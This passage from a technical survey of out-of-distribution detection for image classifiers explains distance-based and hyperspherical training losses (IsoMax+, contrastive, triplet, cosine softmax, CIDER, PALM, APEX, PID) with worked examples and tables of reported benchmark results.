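This can happen even when the loss is almost zero. For example, suppose there are ten classes in ten dimensions, with each prototype one unit from the origin along its own axis. An ID feature twice as long as its prototype, in the same direction, is one unit from that prototype and 2.24 units from each of the others. With s = 10, its loss is about 0.00004. Moving it onto the prototype would lower the loss by less than that, so training does little to move it there. An OOD feature with 0.01 in every entry is 0.99 units from all ten prototypes, so by minimum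 distance it looks slightly more typical than the ID feature. Entropy ranks the two correctly because the OOD feature is equally far from all the classes.

The enhanced version, IsoMax+, removes the lengths. Macêdo and Ludermir divide both the feature and the prototypes by their lengths, and multiply the distances by a learned number δ:

$$d_c(x) = |\delta|\,\left\lVert \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}-\frac{p_c}{\lVert p_c\rVert}\right\rVert$$

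Two vectors of length one are never more than two units apart, and δ lets the network exceed this limit. The prototypes now start at random values, since a zero vector has no direction to normalise. Training still uses a factor of 10, but the score is the distance to the nearest normalised prototype. The classifier has already calculated this distance, so detection takes almost no extra time.

In the ten-class example, the ID feature lands exactly on its prototype after normalisation, while the OOD feature ends up 1.17 units from all of them. Real networks showed the same pattern. Macêdo and Ludermir report these AUROCs, averaged over SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN:

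| Network and training data | IsoMax, entropy | IsoMax, minimum distance | IsoMax+, entropy | IsoMax+, minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 65.5% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 90.8% | 50.1% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 83.7% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 61.9% | 84.4% | 88.6% |

Normalising the features and prototypes improved detection modestly when the score was entropy. Its main benefit was making the distance itself usable as a score. Normalised features were later found to improve detection with the Mahalanobis distance too, although in that case they were normalised after training.

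The gain extended to CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the OOD data, a pair on which IsoMax had struggled. With a DenseNet, FPR95 fell from 70.4% to 21.8%. SVHN was produced separately from the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images, so flaws in their resizing can't explain this result. With ResNet-110, FPR95 fell from 79.2% to 59.0%, which is still high.

Macêdo and Ludermir also compared IsoMax+ with the full Mahalanobis detector, which they again applied to softmax networks. IsoMax+ had the higher AUROC on 10 of 12 combinations, without perturbing the inputs or tuning on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector was better on the other two, TinyImageNet and LSUN for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, by 3.0 and 2.5 percentage points. Macêdo and Ludermir had both worked on the original IsoMax, so these experiments are not an independent replication.

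Normalising also discards the length of the feature vector. The points (1, 0) and (10, 0) from the two-class example become identical, and both have a minimum distance of zero. For vectors of length one, Euclidean distance depends only on the angle between them, so IsoMax+ ranks inputs by their angle to the nearest prototype. It therefore can't detect an input that is unusual only because its feature vector is very long or very short.

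*Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (Macêdo, 2022) presents a third loss in the series, DisMax, which makes the logits depend on the distances to all prototypes. Its score combines the largest logit, the mean logit and the entropy, and the method also adds a regularisation term and temperature calibration. If an input moves farther from every prototype by the same amount, the mean logit falls, which a detector can use. The probabilities stay the same because the softmax function cancels the change.

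## Learning distances from pairs and triplets of examples

IsoMax, the harmonic loss and their variants measure distances but still turn them into class probabilities. Masana and colleagues argue for dropping the probabilities, because they suspect that cross-entropy inherently causes overconfidence by making the network divide 100% probability among the known classes. Their method trains the network by comparing examples with each other. The network outputs only a feature vector, which can lie far from every class.

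The argument has a gap, because a classifier can also reach a total of 100% by giving each of ten classes a probability of 10%. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained softmax classifiers to spread probability evenly in this way on outliers. They included some outliers in training and added a penalty, the confidence loss, that is lowest when an outlier gets the same probability for every class. For a classifier of SVHN house numbers, with CIFAR-10 images as the training outliers, the AUROC of MSP on TinyImageNet rose from 64.6% to 100%. Softmax therefore allows low confidence, but ordinary cross-entropy has no term that rewards it on unfamiliar images.

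The argument also doesn't apply to Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors, which don't use the probabilities. A better reason to compare examples is that the loss then depends directly on distances.

### The contrastive loss

The contrastive loss takes two images at a time. If D is the Euclidean distance between their features, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 D^2 & \text{if the classes are the same}\\[2pt] \tfrac12 \max(0,\, m-D)^2 & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

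The number m is the margin. With m = 10, two images of the same class that are 4 units apart have a loss of 8, so training pulls them together. Two images of different classes at that distance have a loss of 18, so training pushes them apart. Once they are 10 units apart, their loss is zero and training stops pushing them apart.

The margin m sets a scale for distances in feature space, which the softmax loss doesn't do. The total loss is zero only if every class has shrunk to a single point and these points are at least m apart. The loss doesn't constrain how much farther apart they are. It also has no term for images from outside the training classes, so an unfamiliar image can land on one of the points.

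### The triplet loss

The triplet loss compares two distances. Each triplet has an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class:

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + \alpha\big)$$

The triplet loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin α. A class can therefore keep some spread, as long as other classes are sufficiently farther away.

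Suppose α = 1, the anchor is at (0, 0), the positive at (0, 1) and the negative at (1.2, 0). The squared distances from the anchor are 1 and 1.44, so the loss is 1 − 1.44 + 1 = 0.56. If we could move the features directly, one gradient step of size 0.1 would take the anchor to (−0.24, 0.2), the positive to (0, 0.8) and the negative to (1.44, 0). The squared distances would then be 0.42 and 2.86, and the loss would be zero. Real training changes the network's weights instead, which also moves the features of other images.

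The stretch diag(0.1, 1) leaves the softmax loss unchanged if the last layer compensates, but it raises the original triplet's loss from 0.56 to 1.99 by reducing the negative's squared distance to 0.0144. Training with the triplet loss therefore constrains this kind of stretching, unlike training with cross-entropy. It doesn't determine every distance, because if all triplets have zero loss, doubling the length of every feature keeps the loss at zero.

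### Choosing pairs and triplets

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs and 11 trillion triplets, so training can only use a sample. In the example above, a negative at (2, 0) would have given a loss of zero and no gradient. As training separates the classes, most randomly sampled triplets soon give no gradient either, and learning slows down.

More classes make the problem worse. The number of class pairs that have to be kept apart grows from 45 with ten classes to 499,500 with 1,000. Pairs of images from the same class also become rare. A random batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs. If the classes are equally large, about 813 of those pairs share a class when there are ten classes, but only about eight do when there are 1,000.

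The usual remedy is mining, or searching for informative pairs or triplets. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used random triplets for CIFAR-10 but "semi-hard" ones for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. A semi-hard negative, like the one at (1.2, 0), is farther from the anchor than the positive, but by less than the margin. They chose between the two strategies by classification accuracy on validation images. Triplet training still did much worse than cross-entropy on ImageNet-200. They think this is probably because informative triplets are harder to form when the classes are many and varied.

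Training on the hardest examples can make a model generalise worse. *Improving Generalization in Deepfake Detection with Face Foundation Models and Metric Learning* (2025) added a triplet loss to cross-entropy and compared three ways of choosing triplets. On datasets absent from training, the version with hard positives and hard negatives did worse than cross-entropy alone, while the best version improved the average area under the ROC curve by 0.6%. The task was to recognise unfamiliar deepfakes rather than to reject unfamiliar classes, but both involve the same difficulty in choosing triplets.

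A network trained this way has no output layer for classes, so Genç and colleagues give each test image the label of the nearest training feature and use the distance to that feature as the OOD score. As with KNN scoring, this requires storing the training features and searching them for every input. For CIFAR-10 they used features with only 32 entries, so at four bytes per entry the features for the whole training set take up 6.4 MB.

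### Novelties, anomalies and three handwritten digits

Masana and colleagues divide OOD images into novelties, which are related to the training classes, and anomalies, which are not. For a network that recognises dog breeds, a new breed is a novelty and random noise is an anomaly. This is close to the division between near-OOD and far-OOD. However, Masana and colleagues also count some new viewpoints of a known class as novelties, and these would count as ID in OpenOOD.

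They illustrated the difference by training LeNet, a small early image network, on the MNIST digits 2, 6 and 7. One version used cross-entropy, another used the contrastive loss, and a third used the contrastive loss with the digits 0, 3, 4 and 8 as training outliers. The test novelties were the digits 1, 5 and 9, and the anomalies were SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Gaussian noise.

In plots of the outputs, the contrastive loss separated the anomalies from the three digit clusters but left the novelties close to them. Adding training outliers moved the novelties away too. The cross-entropy plots are not directly comparable because they show the three class probabilities, which always lie within a triangle, instead of a feature space. They show low confidence in all three classes for SVHN, which is more evidence that probabilities can add up to one without causing overconfidence.

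Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Material for Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, give the numbers, with FPR95 first and AUROC second:

| OOD data | Cross-entropy | Contrastive | Contrastive with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1, 5 and 9 | 33.76% / 92.33% | 21.05% / 94.48% | 0.16% / 99.95% |
| SVHN | 0.23% / 99.48% | 0.00% / 98.88% | 0.00% / 99.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.86% / 98.96% | 0.01% / 98.87% | 0.00% / 99.54% |
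| Gaussian noise | 0.70% / 98.85% | 0.00% / 98.54% | 0.00% / 99.14% |

On the novelties, changing the loss cut FPR95 by about 13 percentage points to 21%, and adding outliers to the training cut it to almost zero. This near-perfect result depended on favourable outliers, since the training outliers and the test novelties were both handwritten digits from MNIST. On the anomalies, the contrastive loss alone improved FPR95 but slightly lowered AUROC in all three cases.

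### Outlier mining

Masana and colleagues call the third version out-of-distribution mining. It treats an ID image and an outlier as a pair from different classes, so the contrastive loss pushes the two at least m apart. The loss leaves out pairs of two outliers. Treating them as members of the same class would pull all outliers into one cluster, even those as different as a house number and a patch of noise, and a new kind of outlier might not land in that cluster.

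The change adds little computation. Early versions of the contrastive loss passed the two images of a pair through two copies of the network. Masana and colleagues instead pass a whole batch through one copy and form pairs from the resulting features, leaving out pairs in which both images are outliers.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For the main benchmark, they trained VGG networks with 13 layers on CIFAR-10, using SVHN as the training outliers, and then did the reverse. They took their baseline results from Lee and colleagues, and the labels are misleading. The column headed "ODIN" matches the published MSP results figure for figure. The column for the confidence loss with an image generator almost exactly matches the version with real outliers. With the labels corrected, and with the generator's results added from the original paper, the comparison for CIFAR-10 is as follows:

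| Training | Training outliers | Accuracy | AUROC, TinyImageNet | AUROC, LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, scored by MSP | None | 80.1% | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Confidence loss | SVHN | 80.6% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| Contrastive loss | SVHN | 54.0% | 66.2% | 68.4% |
| Confidence loss | Generated | 81.4% | 72.0% | 75.1% |

The methods in the two middle rows used the same outliers. The contrastive loss detected unfamiliar images far better, but it also lowered classification accuracy by more than 26 percentage points. The generator, which needed no real outliers for training, did better on both measures. However, Lee and colleagues tuned its settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. They also tested the real ODIN on AlexNet, an older network, trained with plain cross-entropy. ODIN's AUROCs were 69.1% and 71.9%, slightly above those of the contrastive loss with outliers.

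With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the contrastive loss reached AUROCs of 99.0% on TinyImageNet and 99.3% on LSUN, while the confidence loss reached 100% on both. Accuracy was 68.7% with the contrastive loss and 94.2% with the confidence loss. Masana and colleagues acknowledge the lower accuracy and suggest adding a cross-entropy classifier, as a separate network or a second branch of the same one.

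These experiments can't separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the outliers, because they don't include a contrastive network trained without outliers.

### Traffic signs

The traffic-sign experiment does include one. Masana and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on half the classes of the Tsinghua dataset, reserving 20% of the classes as training outliers and 30% for testing. They kept very similar signs, such as different speed limits, in the same group. The anomalies were noise and patches of background from the street photographs, which a sign detector might pass to the classifier by mistake. These are the FPR95 figures:

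| Method | Training outliers | New signs | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | None | 8.74% | 22.42% | 0.23% |
| Contrastive loss | None | 5.23% | 0.25% | 0.07% |
| Contrastive loss | Other signs | 4.38% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Contrastive loss | Background | 8.65% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Contrastive loss | Noise | 5.72% | 1.51% | 0.00% |

Accuracy was between 98% and 99% in every case, so the large drop on CIFAR-10 isn't inevitable. Most of the improvement over ODIN didn't require training on outliers. Using background patches as outliers even made new signs harder to detect, perhaps because pushing patches away from the clusters doesn't move unfamiliar signs, which start out much closer.

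But the result for new signs depends on how the classes are split. Masana and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random splits, in which a left-turn sign could be ID and its mirror image OOD. The average FPR95 on new signs was 20.85% for ODIN and 21.05% for the contrastive loss. Training with other signs as outliers lowered the average to 16.29%, although the standard deviation of 4.53 points makes the size of this gain uncertain. On background patches, the contrastive loss still did better without outliers, at 1.91% against 8.39%.

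The contrastive loss therefore seems to help with anomalies, while the gain on novelties in the random splits came from the outliers. The gain on anomalies may not come from the loss alone, because ODIN uses softmax probabilities and the contrastive detector uses distances. Masana and colleagues didn't test a nearest-neighbour detector on the cross-entropy network, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the detection method.

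### Generated outliers

Suitable outliers are hard to collect. Lee and colleagues showed that their position matters, using two classes of points on a plane. With 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide, the confidence loss still left the classifier overconfident in regions near the data. The classifier was confident only where there were training points when the 100 outliers were scattered over a square 40 units wide. They therefore trained their image generator to produce outliers near the edge of the ID data.

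*Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Wahd, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model learns to generate each CIFAR-10 class from a code with a single 1 in that class's position. A code with 1s for both airplane and automobile produces an image with features of both. The classifier learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for such images.

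The "metric learning" in this work doesn't compare pairs or triplets. The losses keep the softmax function but replace the logits with scaled cosines between the feature and the class weight vectors, in most cases with a margin. Here are the AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, without and with the generated outliers:

| Loss | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with | SVHN, without | SVHN, with |
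|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.3% | 91.9% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Scaled cosine | 86.9% | 93.4% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| AdaCos | 88.5% | 89.4% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| ArcFace | 87.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| CosFace | 84.4% | 90.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| SphereFace | 87.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

The table only partly supports Wahd's conclusion that the metric-learning losses outperform softmax. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD dataset, softmax beat every other loss when they were trained without outliers, and every loss except scaled cosine when they were trained with them. Scaled cosine with outliers beat softmax on all nine test datasets. Some of its improvement may come from better training in general, because the outliers also raised its classification accuracy from 92.28% to 96.78%, while softmax accuracy fell slightly.

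Later work combines the same techniques in other ways. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) mines outliers during softmax training, choosing a mix of outliers that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a contrastive loss to help with unlabelled training data that contain both ID and OOD images. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the outlier pairs that Masana and colleagues left out, but pushes the two outliers in each pair apart, which, like leaving the pairs out, avoids forming a single outlier class.

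Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate artificial outliers as feature vectors instead of images, so they don't need to run an image generator. Their network, HamOS, has two branches, much as Masana and colleagues had suggested. One is an ordinary softmax classifier, which preserves accuracy. The other maps features to a sphere and trains them with a contrastive loss and the artificial outliers.

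HamOS makes the outliers by starting at the midpoint between two neighbouring class clusters and taking a series of random steps that favour points far from both clusters. It rejects any point that is too similar to ID data. Li and Zhang report that this improved FPR95 over competing methods by 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100. Training on the artificial outliers teaches the network to keep the gaps between clusters empty of ID features, but the encoder may still map a real outlier into the middle of a cluster, where no distance score can detect it.

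## Confining features to a sphere

IsoMax+ and HamOS both divide a feature by its length, so only its direction matters. Many other methods start the same way. They treat the angle between two features as the right distance and impose it during training. A feature of length one lies on the surface of a sphere of radius one, or a hypersphere if it has more than three entries. The stretch diag(0.1, 1) would move most points off this surface. If the class weight vectors also have length one, and there are enough of them, rotations and reflections are the only such transformations still allowed.

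In an ordinary classifier, the logit w_c · f(x) is the product of the lengths of w_c and f(x) and the cosine of the angle θ_c between them. The feature's length is the same for every class, so if the weight vectors are equally long and there are no biases, the classifier predicts the class with the smallest angle. The feature's length then affects only the confidence.

### Cosine softmax

Cosine softmax removes the lengths from the logits:

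$$P(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\cos\theta_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s\cos\theta_k)}, \qquad \cos\theta_c = \frac{w_c\cdot f(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

The scale s is necessary because cosines only range from −1 to 1. With s = 1 and ten classes, even a feature that points exactly along its class's weight vector and directly away from all the others gets a probability of only 45% for that class.

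The loss became popular in face recognition, where a system has to compare people who were not in its training set. Several versions add a margin, which makes the training task harder than the actual classification. For the correct class y, they replace cos θ_y with

$$\cos(m_1\theta_y + m_2) - m_3$$

SphereFace uses m₁ > 1, ArcFace m₂ > 0 and CosFace m₃ > 0, although the original SphereFace keeps the feature's length. Suppose there are two classes, s is 10, and a feature has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct class and 0.4 with the other. Without a margin, the correct class has a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. With m₃ = 0.35, the probability falls to 18% and the loss rises to 1.70, so training keeps pulling the feature towards its class.

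Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, applied cosine softmax to OOD detection, without a margin. Their score is the largest cosine with its sign reversed:

$$S(x) = -\max_c \cos\theta_c$$

The network predicts the scale s for each image from its feature f(x), as s = exp(BN(w_s · f(x) + b_s)). Here w_s and b_s are learned, and BN is batch normalisation, which standardises a value using its mean and spread over a batch. The score doesn't use s, so the detector has no settings to tune on outliers.

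Face-recognition networks usually add a linear layer so that features can point in any direction. Techapanurak and colleagues detected out-of-distribution inputs better without this layer, using the averaged ReLU outputs directly as features. These have no negative entries, so two features are never more than 90 degrees apart.

To compare detectors fairly, they followed a protocol that tunes each detector on one OOD dataset and tests it on the others. They report that their method beat the existing detectors by a large margin, and that it was at least comparable when the other detectors were tuned on images from the test dataset itself.

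However, using the cosine network lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.04% to 78.53% with a Wide ResNet and from 76.97% to 75.65% with a DenseNet. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a standard network for classification and using the cosine network only for detection, which means running two networks.

Later results suggest that confining features to a sphere doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (Noh, Jeong and Lee, 2023) used a fixed scale chosen for classification accuracy. Its DenseNet reached 76.87% on CIFAR-100 with cosine softmax and 76.43% with the ordinary loss, and its ResNet-34 reached 77.78% and 77.70%, respectively.

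### A Gaussian on a sphere

The von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution is the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. Take a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction and a mean μ of length one, and keep only the points z that also have length one. For these points ‖z − μ‖² = 2 − 2μ · z, so the Gaussian density is proportional to exp(μ · z/σ²). Writing κ for 1/σ² and adding a constant Z_d(κ) that makes the density integrate to one gives the vMF density of class c:

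$$p(z\mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot z)$$

When the concentration κ is 0, the points cover the sphere evenly, and as κ grows they gather around the mean direction μ_c. The spread is the same in every direction around μ_c, so the distribution can't describe an elongated cluster.

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) show in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bayes' rule turns these densities into cosine softmax with s = κ if all classes are equally common and have the same κ. Many papers write the scale s as 1/τ, where τ is the temperature.

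Training with cosine softmax doesn't guarantee that the features of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution, because the loss fits only the class probabilities, which, as with Gaussian classes, are compatible with many feature densities. In high dimensions, points from a vMF distribution with κ = 10 lie almost at right angles to the mean direction. Their average cosine with it is only 0.08 in 128 dimensions, and their typical angle from it is 89.7 degrees in 2,048 dimensions. Kobayashi (2025), in *Temperature in Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 with 2,048-dimensional features on ImageNet at s = 10, which corresponds to κ = 10, and the features of the evaluation images were on average only 31 degrees from the weight vector of their class.

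Kobayashi also tried to set the scale from the vMF model. A standard rule of thumb gave a scale of 65,525 and an accuracy of 3.36%. Maximum likelihood gave a scale of 0.14 and an accuracy of 0.10%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The vMF model explains the form of the loss but poorly describes the features that the loss produces.

### Supervised contrastive training

The supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, compares images with each other on the sphere. If z_i is the normalised feature of image i and P(i) is the set of other images in the batch that share its class, the loss for image i is

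$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

It uses all the pairs in a batch, so it needs no search for informative triplets. The exponentials give more weight to images of other classes that lie close to image i.

This requires large batches. In a batch of 512 images, each image has on average about 51 others of its class on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet. To guarantee at least one match, each batch includes every image twice, with different random crops and colour changes. This augmentation also teaches the network to ignore differences in crop and colour, which is a disadvantage if those differences distinguish an outlier.

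SSD+ and KNN+ are detectors for networks trained with SupCon. SSD+ uses the Mahalanobis distance, and KNN+ uses the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. Neither changes the loss to suit OOD detection.

### CIDER

According to *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022), SupCon separates the known classes well enough to classify them but leaves too little room for outliers. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average angle between ID and OOD features was only 29.86 degrees. The paper's method, CIDER, gives every class a prototype μ_c of length one and trains the network on the sum of two losses.

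The compactness loss pulls each feature towards the prototype of its class, c(i):

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)}$$

This is cosine softmax with a fixed scale, which Ming and colleagues set to 10 (τ = 0.1). With ten prototypes at right angles to each other, a feature exactly on its prototype has a loss of 0.0004. If the feature tilts 30 degrees away while staying at right angles to the other prototypes, the loss is still only 0.0016. The loss therefore pulls a feature only weakly towards its prototype once the other classes are far enough away.

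The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)\right)$$

A pair of prototypes 60 degrees apart contributes exp(5), or about 148, to the inner sum, while a pair at right angles contributes 1. The loss therefore acts mostly on classes that are close together. For C classes, it is lowest when every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), an angle of 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 for 100. CIDER's 128 dimensions allow this arrangement for up to 129 classes.

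Ming and colleagues expect this to help because they assume that outliers fall between the classes. For example, a fox resembles both a cat and a dog. If the prototypes of cat and dog are 60 degrees apart, a fox halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. If the prototypes are moved to 96.4 degrees apart and the fox stays halfway, it is 48.2 degrees from each.

The total loss is L_dis + 2L_comp. Recomputing the class means from the whole training set after every step would be slow, so CIDER updates each prototype with the features z of its class as they arrive:

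$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z}{\lVert\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z\rVert}$$

The factor α determines how slowly the prototype moves. The prototypes are running averages and not free parameters, so the dispersion loss can affect the encoder only through the features that enter these averages.

A small network called the projection head computes the 128 numbers from the encoder's feature. Training took 500 epochs (passes through the training set) with batches of 512 images, whereas Noh and colleagues trained their ResNet-34 for 200 epochs with batches of 128. CIDER's default score is the nearest-neighbour distance, as in KNN+.

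Ming and colleagues report these FPR95 figures for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100:

| Training and score | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 78.89% | 84.38% | 83.47% | 84.61% | 86.51% | 83.57% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 87.09% | 84.63% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 61.72% | 80.15% |
| SupCon, Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 31.19% | 77.74% | 79.39% | 80.85% | 66.63% | 67.16% |
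| SupCon, KNN (KNN+) | 39.23% | 80.74% | 48.99% | 74.99% | 57.15% | 60.22% |
| CIDER, KNN | 23.09% | 79.63% | 16.16% | 71.68% | 43.87% | 46.89% |

KNN+ and CIDER use the same network and score, so the 13-point difference between them comes from the training loss. LSUN alone accounts for about half of that difference. On Places365, CIDER's AUROC was 73.43%, slightly below MSP's 74.21%.

Ming and colleagues credit the dispersion loss. They report that CIDER increased the separation between ID and OOD features on CIFAR-10 by 42.36% relative to SupCon, which would take the average angle to about 42.5 degrees. They also argue that wider angles between prototypes are crucial for detection even when they don't change classification accuracy. The comparison with KNN+ can't isolate the effect of the dispersion loss, because CIDER also replaces comparisons between images with comparisons to prototypes.

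CIDER's advantage over SupCon largely disappears in Lunardi and colleagues' tests on time series, such as heart recordings and motion data. On near-OOD series with a single variable, CIDER had an AUROC of 92.78%, compared with 93.14% for KNN+ and 93.83% for SSD+ with normalised features. An ordinary classifier with the Mahalanobis distance reached 91.90%. Their own method, HyperTF, reached 93.94% without a dispersion loss, using cosine softmax and separate encoders for the signal and its frequencies. But CIDER classified the series much better than the SupCon network, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 78.88% against 67.49%.

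### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype assumes that all images of a class point in roughly the same direction. A class such as "lion" may contain close-ups of one animal and distant views of a pride, which needn't look alike to the network. PALM, from *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024), therefore gives each class several prototypes and models it as a mixture of vMF distributions. If p_k^c is prototype k of class c, the probability of the class is

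$$P(c\mid z_i) = \frac{\sum_k w_{ik}^c\exp(p_k^c\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\sum_k w_{ik}^{c'}\exp(p_k^{c'}\cdot z_i/\tau)}$$

The weights w_{ik}^c measure how strongly image i belongs to each prototype. PALM recalculates them for every batch with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a table of similarities until each prototype in a class has a balanced share of the class's images. This prevents one prototype from attracting all the images. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

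Lu and colleagues report that PALM's average FPR on CIFAR-100 is 12.83% lower than CIDER's, apparently meaning percentage points. Later papers list 33.41% for PALM and 46.97% for CIDER, a difference of 13.56 points.

PALM uses the same number of prototypes for every class. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a PALM network on CIFAR-100 with six prototypes per class. They found that 55 of the 600 prototypes were within about eight degrees of a prototype from another class. These pairs came from similar classes, such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip.

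Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It runs the training images through DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components to each class. It picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which falls as the fit improves and rises with the number of parameters. This removed all the collisions by their definition, but the two closest prototypes of different classes were still about nine degrees apart.

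Adapting the number of prototypes to each class lowered average FPR95 from 33.41% to 30.10%. In a control experiment, Peng and colleagues randomly reassigned the chosen numbers to the wrong classes, and FPR95 was 30.81%. This is only 0.71 points higher, less than the 1.29-point standard deviation of the APEX training result, so most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on giving complex classes more prototypes.

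APEX also changes the score. It divides the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a number that is larger for classes with compact, well-separated prototypes. This change lowered the reported average FPR95 to 29.32%, which doesn't match the five FPR95 figures that Peng and colleagues list for the full method; those average 27.70%.

A related method, PID, adjusts the number of prototypes during training and doesn't need an outside model. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* For 50 epochs, PID splits any prototype whose images have more than twice the average variance for its class. For the next 50, it removes any prototype near the class boundary, defined as one whose nearest prototype from another class is less than 2.5 times as far away as the nearest from its own class. After each change, PID waits five epochs for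 the features to adapt.

On CIFAR-100, PID's total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, or fewer than two per class on average. CIDER uses one per class and PALM uses six. PID's average FPR95 was 25.27%.

This result depends heavily on the variance threshold. Changing it from 2.0 to 1.9 gave an average FPR95 of 36.70%, and changing it to 2.1 gave 38.56%. None of the five other values Peng and colleagues tried did better than PALM's 33.41%. Such a narrow optimum may be partly due to chance, and a user without outliers for tuning would have no obvious way to find it. With both splitting and removal switched off, FPR95 was 43.04%, almost ten points worse than PALM, so the rest of the method doesn't reproduce PALM's result.

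APEX and PID compute the Mahalanobis distance from the encoder's features, before the projection head, where nothing confines features to a sphere. The head's first layer can undo a stretch of this space, so both methods still rely on the covariance matrix to correct for stretching.

The prototype methods improved steadily on far-OOD data, but their near-OOD results are mixed. The table gives average FPR95 on the five far-OOD datasets and AUROC on three near-OOD datasets, all for networks trained on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-R is the resized collection published with ODIN, and ImageNet-F is a corrected version.

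| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 | ImageNet-R AUROC | ImageNet-F AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.57% | 72.88% | 70.74% | 76.30% |
| KNN+ | 60.22% | 84.91% | 79.95% | 75.91% |
| CIDER | 46.97% | 87.62% | 77.53% | 73.30% |
| PALM | 33.41% | 92.91% | 80.54% | 70.21% |
| PID | 25.27% | 96.00% | 80.44% | 67.71% |

On CIFAR-10, every step that improved far-OOD detection made near-OOD detection worse, and plain MSP did best. The large gains on ImageNet-R mostly disappear on ImageNet-F, so the newer methods may be responding to flaws in the resizing. Peng and colleagues attribute PID's ImageNet-R result to robustness against changes in style and texture, but the results on the corrected images don't support this.

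### The length that normalisation discards

Discarding the length is a problem if outliers tend to have unusual lengths, and there is good evidence that they do. Noh and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with cosine softmax and found that the features of SVHN images were clearly shorter than those of CIFAR-10 images. With the ordinary softmax loss, the lengths overlapped much more. When they blended images from the two datasets, the features became shorter as the share of SVHN increased.

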